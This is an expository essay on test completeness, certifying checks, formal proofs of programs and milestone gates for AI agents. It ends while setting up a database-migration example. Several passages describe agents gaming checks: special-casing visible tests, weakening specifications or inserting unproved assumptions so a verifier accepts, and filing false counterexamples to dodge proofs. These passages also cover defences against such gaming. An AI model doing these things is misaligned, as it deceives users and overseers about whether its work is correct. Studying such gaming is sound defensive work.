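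### Machines with a limited number of states

Many controllers, communication protocols and user interfaces behave like *finite-state machines*. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step it reads an input, which together with the current state determines its output and next state. Testers of these machines call the set of possible implementations the *fault domain*. They call a test suite "complete" for that domain if every implementation in the domain passes exactly when it behaves as specified. This is stronger than Sunehag's definition of completeness, because a pass also proves correctness.

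A finite set of tests can never prove correctness without a fault domain, because a machine can behave correctly for as many inputs as the longest test has and incorrectly afterwards (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024, *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*).

Take a machine that should output 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, with "next" as its only input. It needs two states, one that outputs 0 and one that outputs 1, each leading to the other. The following machines begin in the same way:

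| Implementation | States | First six outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct machine | 2 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| The second state leads back to itself | 2 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| The third state leads back to the first | 3 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 |

Two steps can't distinguish the correct machine from the one that gets stuck on 1. Three steps are enough if the machine being tested has at most two states. The outputs 0 and 1 must come from different states, so the machine has no other states. If the third output is 0, the machine must have returned to its first state, and from there it repeats the same two steps forever.

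If the implementation may have three states, this argument fails. The third output could come from a new state that also outputs 0, as in the last row of the table, and that machine passes three steps but fails on the fourth. Four correct outputs are enough to prove that a machine with up to three states is correct. If the third output came from the first state, the machine alternates forever. Otherwise all three states are in use and only the second outputs 1, so the fourth output must come from the second state, and the machine then alternates between its second and third states.

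In general, if the implementation has at most *m* states, where *m* is at least 2, *m* + 1 steps are necessary and sufficient for this task. A machine that alternates correctly for a thousand steps and then fails needs at least a thousand states, because it has to keep track of how many steps it has taken. A tester who can limit the program's memory can therefore limit how many steps a fault can stay hidden. But even a single 32-bit variable gives a program more than four billion possible states.

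Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, gave a general way to build such suites, now known as the W-method, which Vasilevskii had found independently. Chow presents it as both valid and reliable for control structures that are finite-state machines. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, state the recipe for implementations with up to *k* more states than the specification. Each test has three parts:

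1. a sequence of inputs that reaches one of the specification's states
2. any sequence of up to *k* + 1 further inputs
3. a sequence that tells the specification's states apart by their outputs

The suite contains every combination of these parts. In the alternating machine, either state can be reached in at most one move, and the two states give different outputs, so part 3 needs no further moves. The longest test therefore has *k* + 2 moves before the last output and *k* + 3 outputs in total, which is three when *k* is 0 and four when *k* is 1.

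The number of sequences rises steeply when there are more inputs. With 13 possible inputs, part 2 has 14 possible sequences if the tester allows for no extra states, 2,380 for two extra states and more than five million for five. Testers can therefore allow for only a few extra states, which Vaandrager and Melse consider unrealistic because each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. Chow left the estimate of the maximum number of states to human judgement.

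### Recent extensions

Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on the number of states with a limit on how far away the states are. The tester chooses a set of input sequences, typically one for reaching each state of the specification, and assumes that every state of the implementation can be reached by one of these sequences followed by at most *k* more inputs. They prove that test suites built with the existing Wp and HSI methods detect every fault under this assumption. Suites built with the H, SPY and SPYH methods don't always do so, although they do under the older limit.

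The gain can be large. One of their examples is a model of the network server in the operating system FreeBSD, with 55 states and 13 inputs. For *k* = 2, the old guarantee covered implementations with up to 57 states, while the new fault domain includes some with as many as 9,309. But it doesn't include every machine of that size, and it may exclude one whose fault appears only after a long, unusual sequence of inputs.

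In *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines*, Huang and Peleska (2026) deal with machines whose inputs are numbers from an infinite range. They assume that the tester knows a finite list of conditions on which the program may branch, a finite list of formulas it may use for its outputs, and a limit on its number of states. In one example, the conditions are whether x is positive, whether it is even and whether it lies strictly between −10 and 10. The output may be 0, x, x², 2x or x + 1. The integers −11, −2, 7 and 14 can then stand in for all integers because they cover every combination of two compatible conditions, and the five formulas give five different results at each of them. The number 2 would be a poor choice because x² and 2x both equal 4 when x is 2.

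These inputs turn the problem into one with a finite alphabet, so the tester can use an ordinary complete suite. The guarantee doesn't cover a program with an extra branch for x = 1000 unless that condition is on the list.

Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to *non-deterministic automata*, which accept a sequence if at least one possible run accepts it, and to automata that assign whole-number weights to sequences. The resulting test suites are complete only for a stated fault domain, as with ordinary machines.

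### Checking each result instead of the program

Testers can avoid assumptions about the program by checking every answer it gives. For the sorting task, a short routine can check each result against the corrected specification. If the program is a lookup table, the routine will reject any wrong answer it gives. This guarantees that every accepted result is correct, but the program may still fail to produce a result when the user needs one.

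A *certifying algorithm* makes this easier by returning evidence along with its answer. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6. A checker can easily confirm that 6 divides both, but a larger number might too. If the program also returns the numbers 3 and −2, the checker can confirm that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must divide the left side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor is larger. The checker has to be correct, but the program that found the numbers can be arbitrarily complicated or badly written.

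For some claims, nobody knows how to produce short evidence. For example, a proposed hospital rota is easy to check against the staffing rules, but if a program reports that no acceptable rota exists, the evidence may be a very long proof.

For other tasks, a random check takes much less computation than repeating the work. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published such a check for matrix multiplication. Suppose a program returns C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The checker chooses a vector r whose entries are 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications, while the standard way to compute AB takes n³.

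The two vectors are always equal if C is right, and equal with probability at most 1/2 if C is wrong. When C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry. The difference between the two vectors is Dr, and one of its entries is a sum in which that nonzero entry multiplies one of the random values in r. Once the other values in r are fixed, changing this one from 0 to 1 changes the sum, so the sum can be zero for at most one of the two choices. After *t* independent repetitions, a wrong product passes with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ, which is less than one in a million for 20 repetitions.

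For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the program returns 51 instead of 50. The check misses the error when r is (0, 0) or (1, 0) and catches it when r is (0, 1) or (1, 1), so the chance of missing the error is exactly 1/2.

This bound holds for every wrong C, however the program produced it, as long as the checker chooses r after receiving C. If an agent knew that r would be (1, 0), it could return any numbers in the second column and still pass. The bound also assumes exact arithmetic. With rounded numbers, the checker must allow for small differences, and a small error may then pass every time.

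### When the agent can see the tests

Whether these guarantees apply to an agent's code depends on how the tester knows that the assumption holds. The polynomial result covers every polynomial of the stated degree, including one that an agent wrote after seeing the test points. If the agent has to submit a fixed number of coefficients or a list of compare-and-swap operations, it cannot pass with a wrong answer, even if it has seen the tests. The same is true if it has to submit a state machine as a table with a limited number of rows and the test suite is complete for that number.

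Ordinary Python code isn't restricted in this way. A function that should compute a quadratic polynomial may contain an if-statement, and its results at three points don't show whether it does, so someone has to find out from the code. When Huang and Peleska use their method to learn a model of an unknown program, they likewise assume that static analysis, which examines code without running it, has supplied the branching conditions and output formulas. A program that reads the clock or a file can also break the assumption of determinism, because the same input may give one result during the test and another in use.

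Uniformity hypotheses are harder to justify for an agent that can see the tests. Programmers who don't know which list a tester will use have little reason to treat that list differently from similar ones, but an agent that knows the list can special-case it. Budd and colleagues rely on a related assumption, the *competent programmer hypothesis*, which says that a program is either correct or close to a correct one. They conclude that a program that passes suitable tests is either correct or "pathological", meaning that it didn't come from a competent programmer who understood the task. A lookup table built from visible tests is pathological in this sense, so their argument doesn't rule it out.

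### What coverage and mutation scores add

Developers often judge a test suite by how thoroughly it exercises the program. Zhu and colleagues define the usual measures. *Statement coverage* is the share of the program's statements that the tests run, and *branch coverage* is the share of its possible jumps from one part of the code to another. To compute a *mutation score*, a tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with a small artificial fault. The score is the share of mutants that give a different output from the original on at least one test, excluding mutants that behave the same as the original on every input.

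Low coverage is a useful warning, because tests can't reveal a fault in code they never run, but high coverage proves much less. The three unit tests run every branch of the lookup table for the sorting task, so both coverage scores are 100%. Changing any number stored in the table makes at least one test fail, so the tests also catch every mutant of that kind. These measures depend on the code the agent wrote, so they can't show that the code for lists outside the table is missing.

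State machines have the same problem. A two-step test of the alternating machine uses both of its transitions but misses the faulty version in which the second state leads back to itself. Chow calls this a transfer error and shows that branch coverage can miss it, because a test may take the right transition without checking which state it leads to.

Under strong assumptions, though, catching all mutants can prove a program correct. Budd and colleagues show this for decision tables, in which each rule lists the conditions under which a program takes certain actions. With 20 yes-or-no conditions and 10 rules, there are more than a million possible inputs but at most 400 mutants of the kind they use. If the tests exercise every rule and catch every mutant that behaves differently from the original table, they distinguish that table from every other table with the same conditions and actions.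 If some table with those conditions and actions describes the right behaviour, passing the tests proves the program correct. The result requires each rule to have a different set of actions, and Budd and colleagues give an example in which it fails without this requirement.

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) measured how much these scores help in practice with code written by language models. Five models wrote Python programs for tasks from four benchmarks, and the researchers found 73,785 faulty programs by comparing the results with reference solutions. They discarded the easy faults and kept 6,066 hard ones, each triggered by fewer than a quarter of the available tests. They then built test suites from tests written by language models, adding tests until each suite matched the score of the whole collection.

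A suite *triggers* a fault if the faulty program gives a different result from the reference solution on at least one test. It *detects* the fault only if the test also contains an expected answer that exposes the mistake. On average, suites triggered 32.9% of the faults when built for statement coverage, 38.9% for branch coverage and 32.2% for mutation score. All three kinds detected only about 1% to 2%. The low figures partly reflect the choice of hard faults, and most of the models were small. The programs were also written from task descriptions rather than by agents trying to pass a visible test suite, so the study doesn't measure how well the scores expose special-casing.

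Most of the loss came from wrong or missing expected answers. As with specifications, a model that sees faulty code while writing a test tends to copy the mistake. Hamidi and colleagues hid the code and had models write new expected answers from the task description, for inputs already known to trigger the faults. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average for the mutation-based suites, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%, but it didn't rise for the coverage-based suites. Even for inputs known to trigger the faults, the models often failed to write the correct expected answer.

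## Proving a program correct and trusting the proof

A proof about a program covers every input, including inputs that no tester would think of. It also doesn't require a list of expected answers, which the models that Hamidi and colleagues tested often got wrong. A person or model derives the proof from the program's text, and a computer checks the reasoning. The usual method goes back to Tony Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which demonstrates it on a program that divides by repeated subtraction.

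### A proof about a loop

The program takes two whole numbers, a and b, neither of them negative, and finds the quotient q and the remainder r:

```
q = 0
r = a
while r >= b:
    r = r - b
    q = q + 1
```

For a = 17 and b = 5, r falls from 17 to 12, 7 and 2 while q rises to 3, and the program stops with 17 = 3 × 5 + 2. The precondition is that a and b are not negative. The postcondition is that a = qb + r and 0 ≤ r < b.

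The loop makes this hard to prove, because the number of passes depends on the input. Hoare's method uses a *loop invariant*, a condition that holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that a = qb + r and r ≥ 0, and the proof has three steps:

1. Before the loop, q is 0 and r is a, so qb + r = a. Since a is not negative, neither is r.
2. Suppose the invariant holds and the loop runs once more. The new quotient is q + 1 and the new remainder is r − b, and (q + 1)b + (r − b) = qb + r = a. The loop runs only if r ≥ b, so r − b is not negative.
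3. The loop stops only when r < b. The invariant still holds at that point, so a = qb + r and 0 ≤ r < b, which is the postcondition.

The invariant must be strong enough for the last step of the proof. Without r ≥ 0, the proof could not rule out that the program divides 17 by 5 and returns 4 with remainder −3, since 17 = 4 × 5 − 3. The proof would therefore fail, even though the program never returns that result.

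Tools such as Dafny and Verus automate most of the proof. A programmer or a language model writes the conditions and the invariant next to the code, and the tool derives small logical statements, called *proof obligations*, and passes them to an automatic solver. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these obligations into five kinds: postconditions, preconditions of any function the program calls, safety conditions such as staying inside an array, loop invariants, and termination. An obligation may go unproved because the program is wrong, the invariant is too weak, or the solver gave up.

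### Programs that never finish

Now let b be 0. The precondition allows this, and all three steps of the proof still work. But if a is 5, the program subtracts 0 from 5 forever, and the invariant 5 = q × 0 + 5 holds on every pass. The postcondition is impossible to meet, because it would require r to be both at least 0 and less than 0. This doesn't contradict the proof, which shows only that the postcondition holds if the program finishes.

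This weaker guarantee, called *partial correctness*, means that if the program finishes, its result is right. Hoare noted in the same paper that the rules gave no basis for proving that a program finishes. Partial correctness is a flawed criterion for completion because an endless loop satisfies it for every task.

*Total correctness* also requires the program to finish. The usual way to prove this is to find a *decreasing measure*, a whole number that gets smaller on every pass through the loop and can't fall below zero. In the division program, r is such a measure if b is at least 1. It starts at a and falls by at least 1 each time, so the loop runs at most a times. If b is 0, r doesn't get smaller, so the termination proof fails. The programmer can then add b > 0 to the precondition, which makes the caller responsible for never passing zero for b.

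A program that has been proved to terminate may still be too slow to be useful. If a is 10¹⁸ and b is 1, a computer that completes a billion passes per second takes about 32 years to finish.

Some programs, such as servers, should never finish. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros et al., 2026) proves two kinds of property for such systems. A *safety* property means that the system never reaches a bad state, and a *liveness* property means that it eventually reaches a good one. A server that ignores every request can satisfy many safety properties, so a user who wants replies needs a liveness proof as well. Liveness proofs usually assume *fairness*, which means roughly that if a step stays possible, the system eventually takes it. A proof that assumes fairness does not show that the real server and its network behave that way.

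### What a proof checker establishes

Proof checkers such as Lean and Rocq accept a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. A small part of the checker, the *kernel*, decides this, so the method used to find the proof doesn't have to be reliable. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is therefore one of the best uses of language models, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and force the agent to try again. Dafny and Verus give less protection against faults in the tool itself, because their users also have to trust the translation of the program into proof obligations and the solver that checks them.

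If the kernel is correct, an accepted proof establishes that the stated theorem follows from the stated assumptions. Everything else that must be right for the program to behave well belongs to the *trusted base*. For a proof about source code, this includes the specification, the mathematical description of the programming language, the compiler, the hardware, and any unverified code the program relies on.

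The Ethereum Foundation published such a list for Lean proofs about SP1, a system that produces short cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Readers have to trust the formal description of the RISC-V processor, the tools that translate it and parts of SP1 into Lean, and the theorem statements and any axioms and hypotheses behind them. They also have to trust that later processing, such as compilation, preserves the meaning of what the tools extracted.

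A proof can treat numbers differently from the computer that runs the program, and the resulting bug can go unnoticed for years. Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* contains a binary search with a proof of correctness, and Joshua Bloch later wrote a similar search for Java's standard library. Both find the middle of a range by adding its two ends and halving the sum. This always works with ordinary whole numbers, but in Java the sum of two large positions can exceed the largest value a 32-bit integer can hold and wrap round to a negative number. The search can then crash on arrays with more than about a billion items. Bloch reported in 2006 that the bug had gone unnoticed in Java for about nine years.

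### Bugs in verified systems

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. By reading the code and testing it, they found 16, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified parts to the network, the disk and the operating system. In one system, a packet delivered twice could break the consistency that the developers had proved. Three were in specifications, and the other two were in the verification tools and could make an incorrect program appear to pass.

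The researchers found no mistakes in the protocols that the proofs covered. The bugs clustered where verified code met unverified code, so the researchers built a tool to test those places, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

The operating-system kernel seL4 is the best-known verified system of that period. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. When its developers presented the proof in 2009, they stated that it assumed the correctness of the C compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the boot code, the cache management, and the hardware. By 2013, researchers had extended the proof to the compiled code for one type of processor, so users of that version no longer had to trust the compiler.

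CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it preserves the meaning of programs, allows a rare comparison between verified and unverified software of the same kind. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported that testing with random C programs had found bugs in every compiler they tried, including CompCert. But CompCert's bugs were in parts the proof didn't cover, and testing that used about six years of processor time found no wrong translations in the verified part.

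Keles (2026) concludes from this history, in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and name the properties they have proved. Experts used to assume that the seL4 and CompCert teams hadn't proved something trivial, because the work was slow, the teams' reputations depended on it, and other researchers examined it closely. Keles argues that AI now produces far more proofs than researchers can examine that closely.

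### Proofs about compiled code

One way to shrink the trusted base is to prove properties of the *binary*, the machine code that the processor runs. The user then doesn't have to trust the compiler, because any bug it introduced would be in the code being verified. The proof also needs no mathematical description of the source language. The user still has to trust the descriptions of the processor and of how the operating system runs a program, and Keles considers even this base large.

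Machine code is long and repetitive, so proofs about it used to take people a great deal of work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The project started from *fuzzing*, a form of testing in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for many open-source libraries. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small piece of code that takes any string of bytes and passes it to the library. The test therefore already implies that no string of bytes makes the program crash.

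Anthropic and Theorem proved that, for 239 entry points, the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Fuzzing could never try all of these inputs, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits.

OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes the method in more detail. The researchers compiled the libraries for RISC-V, a processor design with a comparatively simple instruction set, and automatically converted the fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then wrote the proofs in Rocq. The proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions. The automatic conversion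 makes the proofs easier to trust because it gave Claude little opportunity to choose an easy property to prove.

Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the XML parser libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. If a library needed such a fix before it could be proved correct, the proof covers only the repaired version and doesn't benefit people who still run the old one.

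The guarantee also covers only the library functions that the fuzz tests call, in single-threaded programs, and only within the project's model of RISC-V and Linux. A laptop with an Intel processor runs a different binary, to which the proof doesn't apply. The property is also much weaker than correctness. An XML parser that returned an empty document for every file would never crash, just as the empty-list program met its faulty specification. OpenNET reports one stronger result from the same project, a proof that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the standard for that compression format.

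Other groups have since extended binary proofs to more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the whole run of a Linux program on x86, the design that Intel and AMD processors use. Leip notes that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widespread.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the ARM machine code for the software library behind the messaging app Signal, including that an attacker who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. A reader who trusts Lean needs to examine only those 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the total. That is still as long as a few novels, and a mistake in it could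 undermine the result.

### Getting a verifier to accept an unproved claim

An agent can sometimes satisfy a verifier without proving what the user wanted. Ma and colleagues describe two general ways this can happen. The agent can change the specification, or it can have the verifier assume something instead of proving it.

For example, if the agent verifying the division program deletes a = qb + r from the postcondition, a program that always returns the remainder 0 passes for every positive b. If it adds the precondition a < b, the loop never runs and the hard part of the proof is no longer needed. If it leaves the specification alone but inserts an unproved statement that the postcondition holds, the solver accepts the statement and reports success. Xu and colleagues found that models do such things in their experiments with C programs.

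The countermeasure is to freeze the specification and reject any assumption the agent adds. Ma and colleagues built this into the training of models that write verified code. After each submission, an automated check extracts the specification and requires it to match the original exactly. Another check looks for unproved assumptions, new axioms and instructions to skip part of the code. These checks override the verifier. A complete proof that passes both checks scores between 2 and 3, and a partial proof that passes both scores between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the agent altered the specification scores between −1 and 0. One with added assumptions scores −2 or less, which is lower than the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

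Partial credit could also let an agent earn points by setting itself easy obligations. For example, the condition "true" is an invariant of every loop and proves nothing. Ma and colleagues therefore fix which obligations count before the agent starts.

With this reward, the share of unseen tasks for which the main model wrote a verified program rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a collection of textbook-style programs, and from 56.3% to 100% on SWE-Proof, whose specifications describe fixes to real Python projects. With an ordinary pass-or-fail reward, the share on DafnyBench reached 71.0%.

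In SWE-Proof, however, the proof is about a simplified model of the fix, written as a separate Python program. When the agent also had to change the project itself, only 72.5% of its changes passed the project's withheld tests, up from 59.6% before training. Some of the failures may come from the task being harder, but an agent can prove the simplified model correct and still get the real code wrong.

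Strelbytska and colleagues rely more on preventing the agent from changing the specification. In their benchmark, a model returns only the body of a proof, and a program inserts it into a file that already contains the definitions and the theorem. Their larger system has a proving agent, a reviewing agent and a set of scripts called the gatekeeper, each with its own user account. Only the gatekeeper's account can add a proof to the accepted version, and only after the proof passes automatic checks for cheating and the reviewer approves it.

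The proving agent may also report that a property is false. Such reports have exposed real errors in specifications, but the agent could also make a false one to avoid a hard proof. The reviewer therefore works through the supposed counterexample. In one run, the reviewer rejected such a claim, and the proving agent then proved the theorem.

A frozen specification can still be empty. Strelbytska and colleagues translated existing specifications into the language of Verus and excluded the theorems that Verus accepted without a proof. This removed 145 of 6,070 translations made by a conventional program (about 2%) and 1,235 of 13,608 made by language models (about 9%). The two groups contain different tasks, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, and some of the excluded theorems may have been easy rather than empty.

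Searching for forbidden commands catches only the tricks that the designer has thought of. Lean offers a stronger test because it can list every axiom a theorem depends on. When Anthropic published Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it reported that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. It had also run a *comparator*, a program that confirmed that the theorem's statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. Together, these results let a reader trust the proof without reading it, unless Lean's kernel has a bug. Keles notes that people now raise the possibility that a model found and exploited such a bug. A second, independently written checker makes this less likely.

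### When a proof is worth its cost

For decades, cost ruled out proofs for almost all software. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts CompCert's proofs at eight times the length of the compiler, and the ratio for seL4 was 23 to 1. Language models now write most of the proof text, and inexpensive models are sometimes enough. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6.9 million small verified programs. It proved 83% of the tasks in a set of short programs at 2% of the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which proved 76%. On tasks from real systems, where files are about 30 times as long, it proved 49% and Claude proved 54%.

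The small model reached these figures with up to 100 attempts per task. A sound verifier rejects the failures, so the only drawback of the extra attempts for the user is the computing time they take.

The specification now often takes more work than the proof. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how the head of Claude Code had a model formalise a software package in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because the model also chose what to formalise and what to assume. If nobody reviews the specification, the exercise is best treated as bug-hunting.

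A proof is most valuable when rare failures matter. Suppose a program fails only when one 64-bit number in its input has a particular value. A tester who tries a billion random values per second for a year has about a 0.2% chance of hitting it. Fuzzing tools do better because they track which parts of the code each input reaches, but they can still miss such a case. The fault may never matter in a program that only its author uses, but if it is in a library that reads files from the internet, an attacker can study the code and construct an input that triggers it.

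The effort of verification is also easier to justify for code that many people share. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor recommends starting with widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines and with concrete plans for getting people to adopt the verified version. The best candidates have a short specification that rarely changes. Compression is one, since decompressing the output must return the original input. Keles argues that a user interface is a poor candidate because no formula defines a good one. For an agent's one-off script, writing and reviewing a specification may take longer than reading the script's output.

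Working on a proof can also reveal design bugs before any code exists. Engineers at category.xyz were designing rules to ensure that accounts on a blockchain could pay their fees, and they began a proof when they had only a written description. Within a few weeks, they found a bug in the design. Their proof was about a mathematical model of the rules, and they later proved that the C++ function that enforces these rules is equivalent to the model.

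A project with a proof still needs tests, mainly for the trusted base. The division program's proof requires b > 0, so a tester should check what the surrounding software does when a user enters zero. A server is useful to test with duplicated packets, a full disk and a restart halfway through a write, because Fonseca's team found that verified systems failed under these conditions.

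## Splitting a task into milestones that add up to the goal

People rarely have a single check for a whole task with many steps, such as moving a shop's orders to a new database. They usually split the task into *milestones*, intermediate conditions that someone can check before the agent finishes, and count the task as done once every milestone has passed its check. Passing every check guarantees the goal only if the milestones together imply it and are all still true at the end.

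### Milestones that every success passes through

In automated planning, a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) calls a fact a *landmark* if it is true at some point in every sequence that solves the task. Suppose three blocks, A, B and C, lie on a table, and a robot arm has to build a tower with A on B and B on C. The arm moves one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. "The arm is holding A" is a landmark, because the arm can't put A on B without picking it up. "Nothing is on top of B" is another, because A has to go on B.

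Landmarks are *necessary* milestones. If one of them never came true, the agent hasn't reached the goal, so checking for them helps catch unfinished work. Every successful run passes through all the landmarks, so a check that requires only landmarks is complete as long as it recognises each one when it occurs. But it usually isn't sound. For example, an arm that picks up A and drops it back on the table has passed both landmarks without building anything.

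A landmark can even be incompatible with the goal. In the finished tower, A is on top of B, so the landmark "nothing is on top of B" is false once the arm has succeeded. A user who required every landmark to be true at the end would reject every correct tower.

It is also hard to verify that a fact is a landmark. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently for every task, and their planner uses approximations. If a task has no solution, every fact is a landmark, because there is no solution that lacks it. A list of landmarks therefore doesn't show that the task has a solution.

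Benchmarks for web agents, which operate websites by clicking and typing, also use necessary milestones. *DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a milestone as a stage that any successful run must reach, such as having seen search results for daytime flights from New York to Los Angeles. It uses milestones only to decide when to change the user's request, for instance by adding that the flight must be nonstop, so reaching them doesn't have to guarantee that the task is done. According to *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), the Mind2Web-Live benchmark uses "key nodes", which its designers assume are subgoals that the agent has to visit, to judge whether the agent has completed the task. Visiting them all doesn't guarantee completion, because an agent can visit every necessary page and still book the wrong flight.

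Passing milestones is still evidence of success. *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026) describes a system in which one model splits a web task into subgoals and another carries them out. The system completed 37.2% of its test tasks, and a separate language model judged which subgoals each run had completed. If one successful run and one failed run were picked at random, the successful run had about an 84% chance of having completed the larger share of its subgoals, counting ties as half. The share of subgoals completed is therefore a reasonable measure of progress, and designers can also use it as a bonus in training, but they can't use it to decide whether a task is complete.

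Partial scores can also rank agents in the wrong order. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 met 68.1% of a task's requirements on average and Qwen3.8-Flash met 60.4%. But Qwen met all the requirements in 39.2% of tasks, compared with 36.5% for Claude.

### Milestones that are enough together

A guarantee needs the opposite implication, from the milestones to the goal. Milestones are *jointly sufficient* if the goal holds whenever all of them hold. They don't have to be necessary, though requiring an unnecessary milestone can cause false fails. For example, one plan for moving a database might include the milestone "the export file is on the new server", but an agent could copy the rows directly and never create a file.

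For mathematical proofs, a computer can check that the milestones add up to the goal before any of them has been reached. *ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent system that proves theorems about whether a computer will always meet its deadlines. A main agent splits a theorem into subgoals and gives each one to another agent. To check the split, the main agent writes a skeleton proof of the theorem, in which every subgoal carries the command "admit", which makes the proof assistant Rocq accept it without a proof. If Rocq accepts the skeleton, the theorem follows from the subgoals.

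Suppose the theorem is that n² + n is even for every whole number n, and the agent splits it into two subgoals, one for even n and one for odd n. Rocq can accept the skeleton because every whole number is even or odd. If the agent leaves out the odd case, Rocq rejects the skeleton because the remaining subgoal doesn't cover every whole number.

An accepted skeleton doesn't show that the subgoals are true. If an agent fails to prove one, the main agent splits it further and keeps the finished proofs. At the end, it checks that all the pieces form a valid proof of the original theorem.

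Few tasks have goals written in a formal language that a proof assistant can process. When a goal is in plain language, a person or a model has to argue that the milestones cover it, and a change to the goal can invalidate that argument. For example, if a user asks for a daytime flight and later adds that it must be nonstop, the original milestones no longer cover the request.

Coverage also isn't enough by itself. Passing every milestone guarantees the goal under four conditions:

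1. **Soundness.** Each milestone's check passes only if the milestone holds at that moment.
2. **Execution.** Every check actually ran on the work and passed.
3. **Coverage.** If all the milestones hold at the same time, the goal holds.
4. **Persistence.** Every milestone still holds at the end.

Execution and soundness together imply that each milestone held when it was checked. Persistence implies that they all still hold at the end, and coverage then implies that the goal is met. Persistence is automatic in mathematics, because a proved theorem stays true, but not for files, databases and servers, which can change after a check.

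### The No-False-Success theorem

*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) proves a theorem about agents that work unattended. In its system, Autopilot, a language model first turns the user's goal into a plan made up of states. Each state has a *gate*, a command that returns pass or fail. A scheduler then starts a new agent session for each step. Each session reads the stored plan, does one unit of work and runs the current gate. A run should end in either DONE, which reports success, or STALL, which reports that the task is unfinished.

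The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- **Gate soundness:** if a gate returns pass, its condition holds.
- **Floor enforcement:** a run can reach DONE only through gates that actually ran and returned pass, never because a model declares success.
- **Plan coverage:** the conditions of all the gates on a path to DONE together imply the goal.

Under these assumptions, every run that ends in DONE has achieved the goal. When a run ends in DONE, floor enforcement guarantees that every gate on its path ran and returned pass. Gate soundness then guarantees that each gate's condition holds, and plan coverage guarantees that these conditions imply the goal.

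A gate that is too strict produces false fails, which stall the run but can't cause a false success.

Floor enforcement is a property of the program that runs the gates, so a developer can establish it from the code. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved something similar about recorded verdicts in their system. Gate soundness and plan coverage are harder to establish, and what each one requires depends on how the milestone is worded. Suppose the goal is to fix a bug, and the only gate runs the project's tests. If the gate's condition is "the tests pass", the gate is sound by definition, but plan coverage requires that the bug is gone whenever the tests pass. If the condition is "the bug is gone", coverage is trivial, but gate soundness requires the same thing. With either wording, the developer still has to show that passing the tests means the bug is gone. Small error rates in the gates can also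 add up over a long plan.

### When a passed milestone stops being true

The theorem treats each gate's condition as a fact without a date. But a gate runs at a particular moment, and a pass shows only that its condition held then. Write mᵢ(t) for "milestone i holds at time t", tᵢ for the time of its check, and T for the end of the run. Floor enforcement and gate soundness establish

m₁(t₁), m₂(t₂), …, mₙ(tₙ)

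but to conclude that the goal holds at the end, plan coverage needs

m₁(T), m₂(T), …, mₙ(T)

Getting from one line to the other requires persistence, which Deng's proof uses without stating it.

A database migration shows what can go wrong. An agent has to move a shop's orders from an old database to a new one. The goal is that the new database handles all traffic and contains every order. The plan has two milestones:

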